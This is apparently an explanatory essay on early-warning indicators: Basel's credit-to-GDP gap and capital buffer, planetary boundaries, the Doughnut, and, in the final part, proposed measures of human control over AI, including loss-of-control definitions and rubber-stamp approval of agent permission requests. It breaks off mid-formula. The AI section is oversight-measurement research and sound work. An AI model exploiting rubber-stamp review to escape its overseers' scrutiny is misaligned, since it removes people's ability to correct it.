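The calculation begins with a country's private debt, meaning what households and non-financial firms owe, as a percentage of annual GDP. This ratio has risen over many decades in most rich countries as their financial systems developed, so a high level alone proves little. The gap is the ratio minus its long-term trend:

gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − trend

Statisticians draw the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If c is the ratio in each quarter and μ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of μ that make the following sum as small as possible:

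Σ (cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ [(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them, and a very large λ produces almost a straight line. For ordinary business cycles, which last about seven and a half years, economists use λ = 1,600. The BIS assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long, so the usual conversion multiplies λ by 4⁴ (256), giving roughly 400,000.

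The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules on bank capital, works through the British figures in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). In the first quarter of 2006, private debt was £1,708 billion and GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3 percent. The trend was 128.1 percent, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points. The filter used to estimate the trend included only data up to that quarter, as a regulator at the time would have had to do.

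Since the formula penalises only bends in the trend, steady growth produces no gap. If a country's debt ratio rose by exactly one point every quarter for fifty years, the trend would follow it and the gap would be zero throughout. Detecting only acceleration is reasonable for credit, because financial systems do deepen over time, but an indicator built this way would miss a threat that grows at a constant pace.

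The debt figures also cover different kinds of lending in different countries. The Basel Committee wants them to include loans from every source, at home and abroad, so that lending is still counted when it moves from banks to other firms. Its own tests, however, had to use whatever data each country had. The American series covers all the market debt of households and companies, while the British one covers only sterling loans from banks and building societies. The Committee nevertheless applies the same thresholds to both. These thresholds are set in percentage points of GDP, so the same gap can represent very different shares of a country's debt. A gap of 2 points equals 10 percent of private debt where the debt-to-GDP ratio is 20 percent, but only about 1.3 percent where the ratio is 150 percent.

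### Choosing a threshold from past crises

To test a threshold against past crises, researchers count the missed crises and false alarms it would have produced. Suppose the gap stood at 12, 9, 5 and 1 before four crises, and at 6, 3, 0, −2 and −4 in five quiet periods. A threshold of 10 produces no false alarms but catches only one crisis. A threshold of 4 catches three crises with one false alarm. A threshold of 2 adds a second false alarm without catching another crisis, so it is worse than 4. The choice between 4 and 10 depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm.

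Researchers often compare indicators before settling that question, using a score called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis reading is higher than a randomly chosen quiet one. In the example, the pre-crisis reading is higher in 17 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

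Drehmann and colleagues chose a threshold for each candidate indicator by comparing false alarms with detections. At a threshold of 10, the credit gap caught 67 percent of crises. The ratio of its false-alarm rate to its detection rate was 0.16, which implies false alarms in about 11 percent of quiet periods. An equivalent gap for property prices caught 77 percent of crises but gave false alarms in about 25 percent of quiet periods. For share prices, the detection rate was 69 percent and the false-alarm rate was 41 percent.

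Under the Basel Committee's guidance, banks start to add capital when the credit-to-GDP gap exceeds 2 percentage points and reach the maximum addition when it hits 10. The Committee wanted the gap to cross the lower threshold two or three years before a crisis, because banks have up to a year to raise the capital, but not to cross it in normal times. In its table of 24 banking crises, the average gap over the final year before the crisis exceeded 2 points in 19 cases and 10 points in 15.

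The Committee attributes three of the five missed crises, those in Germany, Switzerland and Japan in 2007 and 2008, to banks' foreign exposures. Germany's gap averaged −11 in the year before its crisis began. German households and firms had not borrowed too much, but German banks held bad American assets, which an indicator of domestic debt does not measure.

The lower threshold seems to depend heavily on one country. Among the nine most severe crises, Britain's had by far the smallest gap three years beforehand, at 2.9 points, and the next smallest was 7.7, in the United States. Without Britain, the Committee could have chosen a much higher value and avoided some false alarms. The Committee says a more formal statistical test supported thresholds of 2 and 10, but that test also used past crises. Thresholds chosen this way remain unproven until they are tested on crises their designers had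 not seen.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Take a crisis rate of 4 percent a year, or one crisis per country every 25 years, and an indicator that detects 75 percent of crises and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet years. Among 100 countries in one year there will be 4 crises, of which the indicator catches 3. The other 96 countries will produce about 19 false alarms. Only 3 of roughly 22 warnings, or 13.5 percent, are right. In general,

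share of warnings that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the crisis rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. This is the same formula by which selective testing turned 20 percent resistance into a reported 67 percent.

The AUROC does not show this problem because it depends on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, but not on the crisis frequency p. Better detection would hardly help. Even if an indicator detected every crisis, only 17 percent of its warnings would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead would raise that share to 24 percent.

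A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In this example, a warning raises the estimated risk of a crisis from 4 to 13.5 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 percent. Acting on the warning makes sense if the damage it would prevent in a real crisis is more than about seven times the cost of the precaution. That could justify asking banks for extra capital but would not justify closing them.

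The share of warnings that prove right also depends on the period they cover. If the chance of a crisis is 4 percent a year, the chance of one within three years is about 11.5 percent, and about a third of three-year warnings would be right if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. With the rates that Drehmann and colleagues found for the credit gap, the share would be about 45 percent, provided those rates also applied to future crises. For slow threats, it is therefore more realistic to use an indicator to judge whether trouble is likely within several years than to predict the year.

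Some evidence suggests that indicators may not even show which countries a crisis will hurt most. The economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel (2009) used conditions in 2006 and earlier to try to explain how badly each of 107 countries suffered in 2008. They measured the damage through changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, and could not link most of the commonly cited causes to that damage. A companion paper that added each country's trade and financial ties to the United States did little better. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning systems deserved scepticism, since such systems must also predict when a crisis will come.

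Rose and Spiegel's result is compatible with those of the BIS because the studies address different questions. The BIS studies test whether a country's debt tends to accelerate before its banks get into trouble, using data from several decades and many crises. Rose and Spiegel ask which countries were hurt most by one shock. A country with modest debts can lose a great deal when its customers stop buying, as the German case suggests. The credit gap is therefore reasonable evidence of domestic vulnerability, but it only weakly indicates how severe the next crisis will be.

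### Objections to the trend filter

The Hodrick-Prescott filter is the most criticized part of the gap. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, used 63 successive versions of the official data to calculate the American gap as officials would have seen it at the time, then compared it with the gap calculated from all the data to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mostly from the trend, which the filter estimates badly at the end of a series because later values of the ratio are not yet available, and only slightly from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. In the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, the real-time gap was high enough to trigger a requirement for extra bank capital, but the revised gap was not. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that acting on those signals could have cut lending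 substantially while raising interest rates only modestly, and would have slowed the recovery from the 2001 recession.

James Hamilton's *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2018) argues that the filter creates patterns that are not in the data, and proposes a simple regression on past values instead. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) finds that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the debt ratio over the past four years. British figures support this. Between early 2003 and early 2007, the gap grew by 11.7 points and the four-year change in the ratio grew by 12.2. If the two measures are nearly equivalent, the gapShows recent growth in the debt ratio more than it shows how far debt is from a sustainable level.

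The BIS reply, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* by Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that many of the criticisms are accurate but think the critics mistake the gap's purpose, which is to give regulators a common starting point. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Drehmann and his colleague James Yetman acknowledge Hamilton's point that the filter can create "spurious dynamics", but find that the proposed replacements have problems of their own.

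On warnings alone, the BIS has the better argument. Its tests used the trend as it would have looked at the time, so the gap's record of predicting crises already reflects the filter's errors. The tests did use revised credit and GDP data, but Edge and Meisenzahl themselves found that those revisions matter little. The criticism does undermine the claim that the gap measures excess credit, though an indicator can predict crises fairly well without measuring what it is named for.

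The American signals also show how much judging a warning depends on the scoring method. Edge and Meisenzahl treat the reading for the second quarter of 2003 as misleading. The Basel Committee's table includes that quarter in a yearly average gap of 9.3 and labels the year as the fifth before the 2007 crisis. The reading can be counted as a false alarm or a very early warning, depending on how long one is prepared to wait for a crisis, and the right choice cannot be determined from the data.

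### The buffer guide

The credit gap has a direct link to policy that most of the ESRB's indicators lack. After 2008 the Basel Committee created the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in a credit boom and may use when the boom ends. The buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total of a bank's loans and investments in which risky ones count for more. The guide converts the gap into a buffer as follows:

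- at a gap of 2 or less, the buffer is zero
- between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8 percent
- at a gap of 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5 percent

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets in that country would need another €1.25 billion of capital. Foreign banks that lend there must also hold the buffer against those loans, so a borrower cannot avoid it by going abroad.

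If British regulators had applied the guide automatically, the timing would have been quite good. The gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 9.7 in the second quarter of 2006. With a quarter for the figures to appear and a year's notice, banks would have had to hold about 2.4 percent by the third quarter of 2007, when the crisis began. This test favors the guide, though, because the Committee chose the thresholds with that crisis in mind.

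The gap kept growing during the crisis, reaching 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling. An automatic rule would have demanded the full buffer when banks most needed to use it. Regulators can therefore cut the buffer immediately, and the Committee advises them to consider market stress as well as credit when they do. This is a sensible use for an index like the CISS. Danielsson objects that this use would let capital fall at the wrong time, but the buffer exists so that banks can absorb losses in a crisis and keep lending.

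Regulators must calculate and publish the gap, but they may depart from the buffer guide if they explain why. The ECB (2019) calls this approach "guided discretion". An ESRB recommendation (2014) notes that a directive had written the Basel guidance into EU law. The latest version of that guidance, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), keeps the gap as the common reference but does not require it to play a dominant role.

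Discretion lets officials ignore a reading they know is distorted, such as the Czech and Slovak gaps, which were misleading for years because banks had removed bad loans from their books after the 1990s. Officials can also use that discretion to ignore a reading that is merely unwelcome, and in a boom they are under pressure to do so. The requirement to publish the gap offers some protection, because anyone can compare it with the buffer the regulator chose.

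The 2026 guidance also describes how regulators can depend less on warnings. They may set a buffer above zero in ordinary times, when the gap gives no signal, so that banks can draw on it after a shock unrelated to credit. Banks bear a small permanent cost in return for protection against crises that the indicator misses. For threats with no tested indicator, a standing precaution like this may be more useful than a better dashboard.

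### Warnings with a duty to act or explain

Where the buffer guide does not apply, the ESRB has to rely on persuasion. It can issue warnings about significant risks and recommendations for particular remedies. Neither is binding, but anyone who receives a recommendation must either act on it or justify not doing so, a rule known as "act or explain". The ESRB's board can decide by majority, so a country cannot block a warning about itself.

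By the end of 2024 the European Systemic Risk Board had issued four warnings or rounds of warnings and 30 recommendations. According to its review, recipients of the recommendations complied fully in 61 percent of cases, largely in 16 percent and partially in 3 percent. In the remaining 20 percent they took no action but gave a sufficient explanation. The review mentions one case of non-compliance, concerning sudden demands for cash collateral in financial markets.

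These figures probably make the system look stronger than it is. The ESRB awards the grades itself, and its first vice-chair led the review. Each grade for each recipient counts once, so a recommendation to 90 authorities weighs far more than one to a single authority. An authority counts as compliant if it takes the recommended steps, whether or not the risk falls.

Between 2016 and 2021, the ESRB issued warnings, which had no legal force, to 18 countries about their housing markets. All 18 tightened their rules, mostly by raising capital requirements or limiting what people could borrow. The ESRB later judged these measures sufficient in eight countries and inadequate in ten, and it followed up with recommendations to eight of those ten. The review does not show how many of the 18 would have tightened their rules without a warning.

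In September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the ESRB issued a general warning about the financial system. Some of the risks it described did not materialise. That part of the warning was a false alarm under the definition used to test thresholds, but the ESRB argues that the warning helped supervisors push through needed reforms. If that is true, the warning helped prevent some of the events that would have confirmed it. The credit gap's record will have the same problem as regulators use it more, because whenever a timely buffer prevents a crisis, the signal that prompted the buffer will count as a false alarm.

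## How planetary boundaries set limits without a past collapse

Unlike the Basel Committee, the scientists who set planetary boundaries have no past crises to fit their thresholds to. Their framework covers nine processes that help keep the Earth habitable, including the climate, the water cycle and the flow of nutrients, and sets a limit for each that human activity should not exceed. Johan Rockström, a Swedish environmental scientist, proposed the framework with colleagues in 2009. Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which Rockström directs, has published the readings every year in its Planetary Health Check.

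### From a process to a limit

Scientists begin with a process, such as the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. They then pick a control variable, a quantity they measure to track the state of that process. Their baseline is the Holocene, the mild and fairly steady period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. They estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range of values in which serious damage might begin, and place the boundary at its cautious end. The far end is the high-risk line, beyond which they consider severe damage likely.

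Civilisation has lasted through the Holocene, which is good evidence that it can last under Holocene conditions but much weaker evidence that it could not last under others, because it has never been tested under them. Scientists therefore need other evidence to estimate where damage begins. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) describes several kinds, which differ from one boundary to the next. For particles in the air, the evidence comes from volcanic eruptions and models, which suggest that monsoon rains can shift when one hemisphere's air becomes much hazier than the other's. For fresh water, the boundary is roughly the upper end of the variation before industrialisation, so it marks where conditions became unusual, which may not be where they become harmful.

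Carbon dioxide (CO₂) is the clearest case. It is the main heat-trapping gas that people emit, and instruments in Hawaii have measured it directly since the late 1950s. Its concentration was 180 to 200 parts per million (ppm) in the ice ages and about 280 in the Holocene. Ancient climates and computer models suggest that the risk of irreversible change, such as the large-scale melting of polar ice sheets, increases significantly above 350 ppm, so scientists put the boundary there and the high-risk line at 450. The 2025 reading was 423, which gives

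position in the zone = (reading − boundary) / (high-risk line − boundary) = (423 − 350) / (450 − 350) = 0.73,

or 73 percent of the way through what Sakschewski and colleagues call the zone of increasing risk. This is the normalisation formula from the first section, with the boundary and the high-risk line in place of the lowest and highest values.

The 73 percent measures how far the reading is through the zone, not the probability of damage. Damage becomes more likely further into the zone, but Sakschewski and colleagues say that nobody can yet describe that increase precisely. The figure also depends on the zone's width. The scientists lowered its upper end from 550 ppm in 2009 to 450 in 2015. On the 2009 scale, a reading of 423 would be a little over a third of the way through.

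Climate has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the extra heat added by all human influences together, in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1, its high-risk line is 1.5 and the 2025 reading was 2.97. The same formula gives 394 percent, so climate change in the same year looks either fairly bad or extreme, depending on the variable. Part of the difference arises because radiative forcing also includes methane and other gases, but the two high-risk lines are also inconsistent. By a standard approximation, CO₂ at its high-risk line of 450 ppm adds about 2.5 watts on its own, so the lines would match only if other influences, such as reflective particles, cancelled about a watt. Radiative forcing is the more complete measure, but estimating the human share of it requires climate models, while anyone with the right instrument can check the CO₂ figure.

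### Boundaries and tipping points

A tipping point is a natural threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself. Melting sea ice, for example, uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. A planetary boundary is a limit that people set. Sakschewski and colleagues compare a tipping point to a cliff at the end of a road and a boundary to a stop sign in front of it. They have only a rough idea of where most tipping points are. In *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026), Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, instead compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. Her comparison is probably better, because some of the nine processes may have no tipping point.

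Even organisations close to the planetary boundaries project confuse boundaries with tipping points. The World Economic Forum's *From targets to action* (2025), which presents a joint initiative with the Potsdam Institute, states that people have breached six of nine planetary "tipping points". If that were true, six self-reinforcing collapses would already be under way, which the boundary readings do not show.

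For most processes, nobody has calculated how far the boundary is from the tipping point. Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to derive boundaries systematically from tipping points. For climate, the margin may be too small. They treat 350 ppm of CO2 as consistent with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, yet they also cite estimates that coral reefs and parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could tip between 1 and 1.5 °C.

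### Seven breaches in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Sakschewski and colleagues found that human activity had exceeded seven of the nine boundaries, including ocean acidification for the first time. All seven trends were getting worse. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remained within their limits. The last column of the table applies the CO₂ formula to each control variable.

| Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 reading | Position in the zone |
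|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 73% |
| Radiative forcing (watts per m²) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 394% |
| Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | over 100 | over 100% |
| Plant growth that people appropriate (% of pre-industrial growth) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 200% |
| Remaining forest (% of original) | 75 | 54 | 59 | 76% |
| Land with disturbed stream flow (%) | 12.9 | 50 | 22.6 | 26% |
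| Land with disturbed soil moisture (%) | 12.4 | 50 | 22 | 26% |
| Mined phosphorus on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | 240% |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | 515% |
| Aragonite saturation of the sea surface | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 18% |
| Difference in haziness between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | within boundary |
| Ozone (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | within boundary |
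| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing (%) | 0 | none | no figure | unknown |

The count of seven gives ocean acidification, which is just over its boundary, the same weight as nutrient flows, where nitrogen is more than five zone-widths past the boundary. The last column is also distorted, because the zones differ so much in width. Disturbed stream flow is at nearly twice its boundary but only 26 percent of the way through a very wide zone.

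The Potsdam Institute also publishes a single-number summary, the median of the 13 control variables, and uses it to place the planet near the top of the zone of increasing risk. This summary is a composite index whose weights nobody chose deliberately. Four processes count twice because they have two control variables each, and one of the 13 variables has no figure.

The Potsdam Institute's current *Planetary Health Check* (2026), published on 21 September, again finds seven boundaries transgressed. Thompson gives its CO₂ reading as 426 ppm, or 76 percent of the way through the zone. Radiative forcing has risen to 3.1, according to its companion site, Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that climate, the living world, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone,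 while forests, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) notes that all seven are at their worst recorded levels. Conditions therefore worsened over the year, although the number of transgressed boundaries did not change.

Comparing the summaries of the two editions also requires care, because Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) lists 14 readings, one more than the previous edition. An added reading can shift the median even when the other 13 stay the same.

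### Why the count is not a trend

Scientists revised the planetary boundaries between 2009 and 2025, so the rising count of breaches does not measure environmental change alone. Popular accounts such as The Field Company's *Planetary Boundaries Explained* give the count as three in 2009, four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025.

| Year | Breaches | New on the list | What the scientists changed |
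|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | climate, biodiversity loss, nitrogen | first version; two of the nine processes had no limit yet |
| 2015 | 4 | land | they measured remaining forest instead of the area under crops |
| 2023 | 6 | fresh water, synthetic substances | they measured stream flow and soil moisture instead of water consumption, and judged synthetic substances for the first time |
| 2025 | 7 | ocean acidification | they raised their estimate of the pre-industrial state |

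All four boundaries added to the list of crossed boundaries since 2009 came with a new control variable, a first assessment or a new baseline. The 2009 and 2015 assessments rated fresh water as safe because they looked at how much water people consumed. Under the current definition, the disturbance of soil moisture passed its boundary around 1940. Forests had shrunk below 75 percent of their original area before 2009, and companies had been releasing untested chemicals for decades. Under today's definitions, the count for 2009 would therefore probably have been six, and ocean acidification would be the only later addition.

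The ocean acidification breach depends on a revised baseline. Seawater absorbs part of the CO₂ that people emit, which makes it more acidic and reduces the carbonate that corals and shellfish need. The control variable is the ratio of the carbonate in the water to the amount that keeps aragonite, a mineral in many shells, from dissolving. Water with a value below 1 is corrosive. The boundary is 80 percent of the average in 1750. Earlier assessments put that average at 3.44, for a boundary of 2.75. Newer model simulations put it at 3.57, which raises the boundary to 2.86, and the old boundary is now the high-risk line. The latest reading is 2.84, which breaches the new boundary but would have been safe under the old one.

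Scientists should use the best available baseline, and Sakschewski and colleagues cite an independent study that also found a breach. But a higher estimate for 1750 does not clearly make today's water more dangerous. Scientists chose the 80 percent rule to keep polar water from becoming corrosive over large areas, and whether a shell dissolves depends on the carbonate around it now, not in 1750. A stricter limit follows more naturally from a separate concern, which may well be valid, that the size of the change harms species adapted to the older conditions.

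Revisions can also make a stable situation look worse. The share of land with disturbed stream flow was 18.2 percent in the 2023 assessment and 22.6 percent in 2025, but new data and a later observation period also raised the boundary from 10.2 to 12.9 percent. Relative to the boundary, the share barely changed, from 1.78 times in 2023 to 1.75 times in 2025.

The longer series for single control variables are a better guide to trends. Thompson notes that CO₂ passed 350 ppm in 1987. It has kept rising since, and later choices of boundary do not affect that finding.

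### Substances without a number

The "novel entities" category covers things people have added to the environment, including synthetic chemicals, plastics, nuclear waste and genetically modified organisms. Its control variable is the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing. The boundary is set at zero on the precautionary principle, not from an estimate of how much the Earth can tolerate. Releasing one such chemical breaches the boundary, so the conclusion that it has been breached is almost certainly right, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

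Sakschewski and colleagues set three conditions for a good control variable: it should be measurable, robust and directly linked to effects on the Earth system, and global in scope. They concede that scientists struggle to measure the current one. It also meets the second condition poorly, because it tracks regulators' work rather than the state of the environment. If governments tested every chemical and approved them all, the reading would drop to zero while the chemicals kept accumulating. The variable also leaves out nuclear waste and modified organisms.

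"Adequate" testing is also hard to define. Chemicals act in mixtures, and a thousand chemicals form almost half a million pairs. Sakschewski and colleagues cite chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as a reason for strict testing. But industry adopted these gases around 1930 partly because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, so they would probably have passed an ordinary safety test.

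In 2022, Linn Persson and colleagues proposed one alternative, a set of indicators that follows substances from production and release to their spread and effects. Sakschewski and colleagues support this approach and already chart several such series, including plastic production, pesticide use and antibiotic consumption. These series are proxies, but they provide actual numbers that can fall as well as rise. The 2026 edition gives novel entities special attention, but Globaïa still lists the category as breached and "not quantified".

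### Disputed thresholds

In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that a "safe operating space" for biodiversity is too vague to be scientific and encourages harmful policies. They said that ecologists have no evidence of a particular global extinction rate at which ecosystems fail, and that calling a limit safe invites governments to accept losses up to that point. Rockström and colleagues replied the same year that the critics had misread the framework. They wrote that it does not assume a global tipping point for every process or permit people to degrade nature until they reach a boundary.

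The reply corrects a misreading but mostly doesn't answer the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary. The baseline for extinctions is 1 per million species a year, the boundary is 10 and the high-risk line is 100. These round multiples suggest that the limits were chosen more for convenience than from measurement. For this boundary, though, the exact value hardly matters, because the current rate is above 100 and would exceed any limit between 2 and 99. An arbitrary limit is a much bigger problem when the measured value is close to it, as it is for ocean acidification.

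Sakschewski and colleagues cite a second set of limits as support. In 2023 the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, developed its own control variables and thresholds for five of the nine areas and broadly agreed on which ones people had exceeded. This agreement gives some support to the method, but less than it seems to, because Rockström also co-chaired the Commission. The Commission's work also shows unusually clearly how limits depend on value judgements. It set a "safe" limit of 1.5 °C of warming and a "just" limit of 1 °C, because vulnerable communities already suffer severe harm below 1.5 °C. Both limits rest on the same climate science, but they differ because of whom each is meant to protect.

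Events since 2018 partly support the critics' worry about policy. Companies can now use methods that divide a boundary into shares and check whether a product stays within its share. This treats the limit as a budget to spend, regardless of what its designers intended. Sakschewski and colleagues accept that how to divide the remaining space is a political and moral question as well as a technical one.

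### Regional damage and linked processes

A global figure can stay within its boundary while whole regions are in danger. The worldwide ozone average is within its boundary, but a hole still opens over Antarctica. The variable for airborne particles is even more misleading, because it measures only the difference in haziness between the northern and southern hemispheres. If the southern hemisphere became as polluted as the northern, the reading would fall to zero and wrongly suggest an improvement. Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that particle levels in some areas already exceed safe thresholds and affect rainfall and health.

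Parts of Asia and Europe use far too much nitrogen fertiliser, while soils in sub-Saharan Africa often receive too few nutrients to replace what crops remove. A global nitrogen cap of 62 million tonnes does not show that some farmers should use more. The 2025 edition rightly adds regional maps for nitrogen, phosphorus and river basins, although the phosphorus map mostly spreads the global limit evenly over the world's cropland. The edition warns that real local limits may differ considerably.

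The links between processes are harder to deal with, because the framework sets each of its nine limits as though the other eight processes would stay healthy. Researchers have proposed, for example, that the Amazon rainforest could tip into a drier state once people clear about 40 percent of it, but with warming in the range of the Paris climate agreement, the estimate drops to between 20 and 25 percent. By these estimates, the forest could tolerate 30 percent clearing in a stable climate but could tip at that level with this much warming.

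Improving one indicator can also worsen another. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight, so removing them from the air saves lives but exposes more of the warming that greenhouse gases cause. Sakschewski and colleagues have mapped such connections and roughly estimated their strength. They have not yet used this map to adjust the boundaries, and they say a comprehensive, quantified version still has to be built.

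### The Doughnut

Planetary boundaries set a ceiling on human pressure but do not show whether people have enough to live on. The economist Kate Raworth therefore added a floor in 2012. The inner ring of her diagram, known as the Doughnut, marks minimum standards for needs such as food, health, education and political voice, and the outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. The aim is for humanity to live between the rings. Amsterdam has used the model for a "City Portrait" that guides its long-term plans, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025).

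Andrew Fanning and Raworth turned the diagram into a monitoring system in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Nature, October 2025). They track 35 social and ecological indicators annually from 2000 to 2022. Because they apply the same definitions throughout, their trends avoid the main flaw of the breach count. Global GDP more than doubled over the period, but deprivation fell only modestly and ecological overshoot increased. Progress in reducing deprivation would have to be five times faster to meet everyone's needs by 2030.

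Breaking the global totals down by country shows that the richest fifth of countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, cause more than 40 percent of the yearly overshoot. The poorest two-fifths, with 42 percent of the people, bear more than 60 percent of the social shortfall.

Social floors are in one respect easier to defend than planetary ceilings, because societies have often seen what happens to people who go without food or schooling, while boundary scientists lack such evidence of past failure. A similar floor for human participation in decisions that AI systems take over would have to be set without a comparable record of failures.

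## What an indicator of human control over AI would measure

Setting a minimum for human participation requires a way to measure it, and there is no agreed measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even long discussions of losing control to AI often leave "control" undefined. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption of something they depend on is enough.

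An indicator of human control also needs to specify whose control it measures and at what level. When a bank automates its lending, its directors may gain control over how much it lends while its loan officers lose control over who gets a loan. An indicator that left this unspecified could rise or fall in this case, and either result would be defensible.

### Five quantities

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a week and a model handles most of them. At least five things about this arrangement are worth measuring separately, though people often treat them as one.

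| Quantity | At the bank | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much people use AI | The model reads all 2,000 applications | Usage records |
| How many decisions AI makes | It settles 1,900; officers settle 100 | A log of who or what settled each case, and an agreed definition of a decision |
| Whether people can and do overrule it | Officers may change any result and changed 20 last week | Override records, time spent on each case, tests with planted errors |
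| Who sets the goals and options | Directors set the lending target; the model picks the loan terms that officers see | Records of discarded options, and options that people drew up without AI |
| Whether people could take the decisions back | The five remaining officers could decide 300 applications a week | A trial with the model switched off |

Usage is by far the easiest to measure, because AI companies record it anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, samples enough conversations to follow usage hour by hour (Anthropic, 2026). The ability to take decisions back from AI is the hardest to measure, because ordinary records don't show it. If the bank dismissed three of its five officers, the first four rows of the table might not change, but the number of applications people could decide each week without the model would fall from 300 to 120.

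### Metrics for the economy, culture and politics

The most developed list of indicators, from Kulveit and colleagues, consists of suggestions without data or thresholds. One way to test each indicator is to ask what could move it in the alarming direction without people losing any control.

| Metric proposed by Kulveit and colleagues | A harmless reason for it to move |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP (a fall is the warning) | Oil prices rise and energy companies' profits grow |
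| AI's share of GDP | People buy more AI services that they direct themselves, such as translation |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | An airline lets a model set fares within limits that managers review every month |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Software reorders office supplies under a fixed cap |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries relative to human-centred ones | A boom in technology shares |
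| AI-made share of popular content | People who can't draw use AI to illustrate stories they wrote |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Shy people rehearse conversations with a chatbot, then have them with friends |
| Changes in how culture spreads | A new video platform becomes popular |
| AI's tested ability to persuade people or create ideologies | A laboratory tests a stronger model that nobody uses for this purpose |
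| Complexity of legislation | Parliament regulates a technical subject in more detail |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | Court clerks search old cases with AI and check what it finds |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms (a fall is the warning) | A divided parliament blocks what most voters wanted |

Every metric fails this test, but the list still has some use, because several metrics moving together would be harder to explain away than any one of them. Most of the metrics measure how much people use AI or how many decisions it makes. Unsupervised spending gives some indication of oversight, and the last metric gives some indication of who sets the goals, but none of them measures whether people could take a decision back.

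The metrics can also miss a real loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. If an AI system drafted short, clear laws and legislators passed them without much thought, the indicator would improve.

The main difficulty is telling helpful augmentation from harmful displacement, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and the state, but influence is not the same as loss of human control. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be more powerful than before, provided she still decides what the program is for. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the erosion of human agency at the US research organisation RAND, says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that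 AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations.

Even the loss of a skill is weak evidence that people have lost control. People who navigate by satellite have mostly forgotten how to steer by the stars, but few of them have less say over where they go. Adoption figures therefore need support from other evidence, such as interviews with the people using the AI or signs that they approve its decisions without examining them.

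### Detecting rubber stamps

Approval records are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and warns that constant clicking leads people to stop paying attention. That may well be true, but the 93 percent doesn't show it. The share of proposals that reviewers reject is

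override rate = bc + (1 − b)e,

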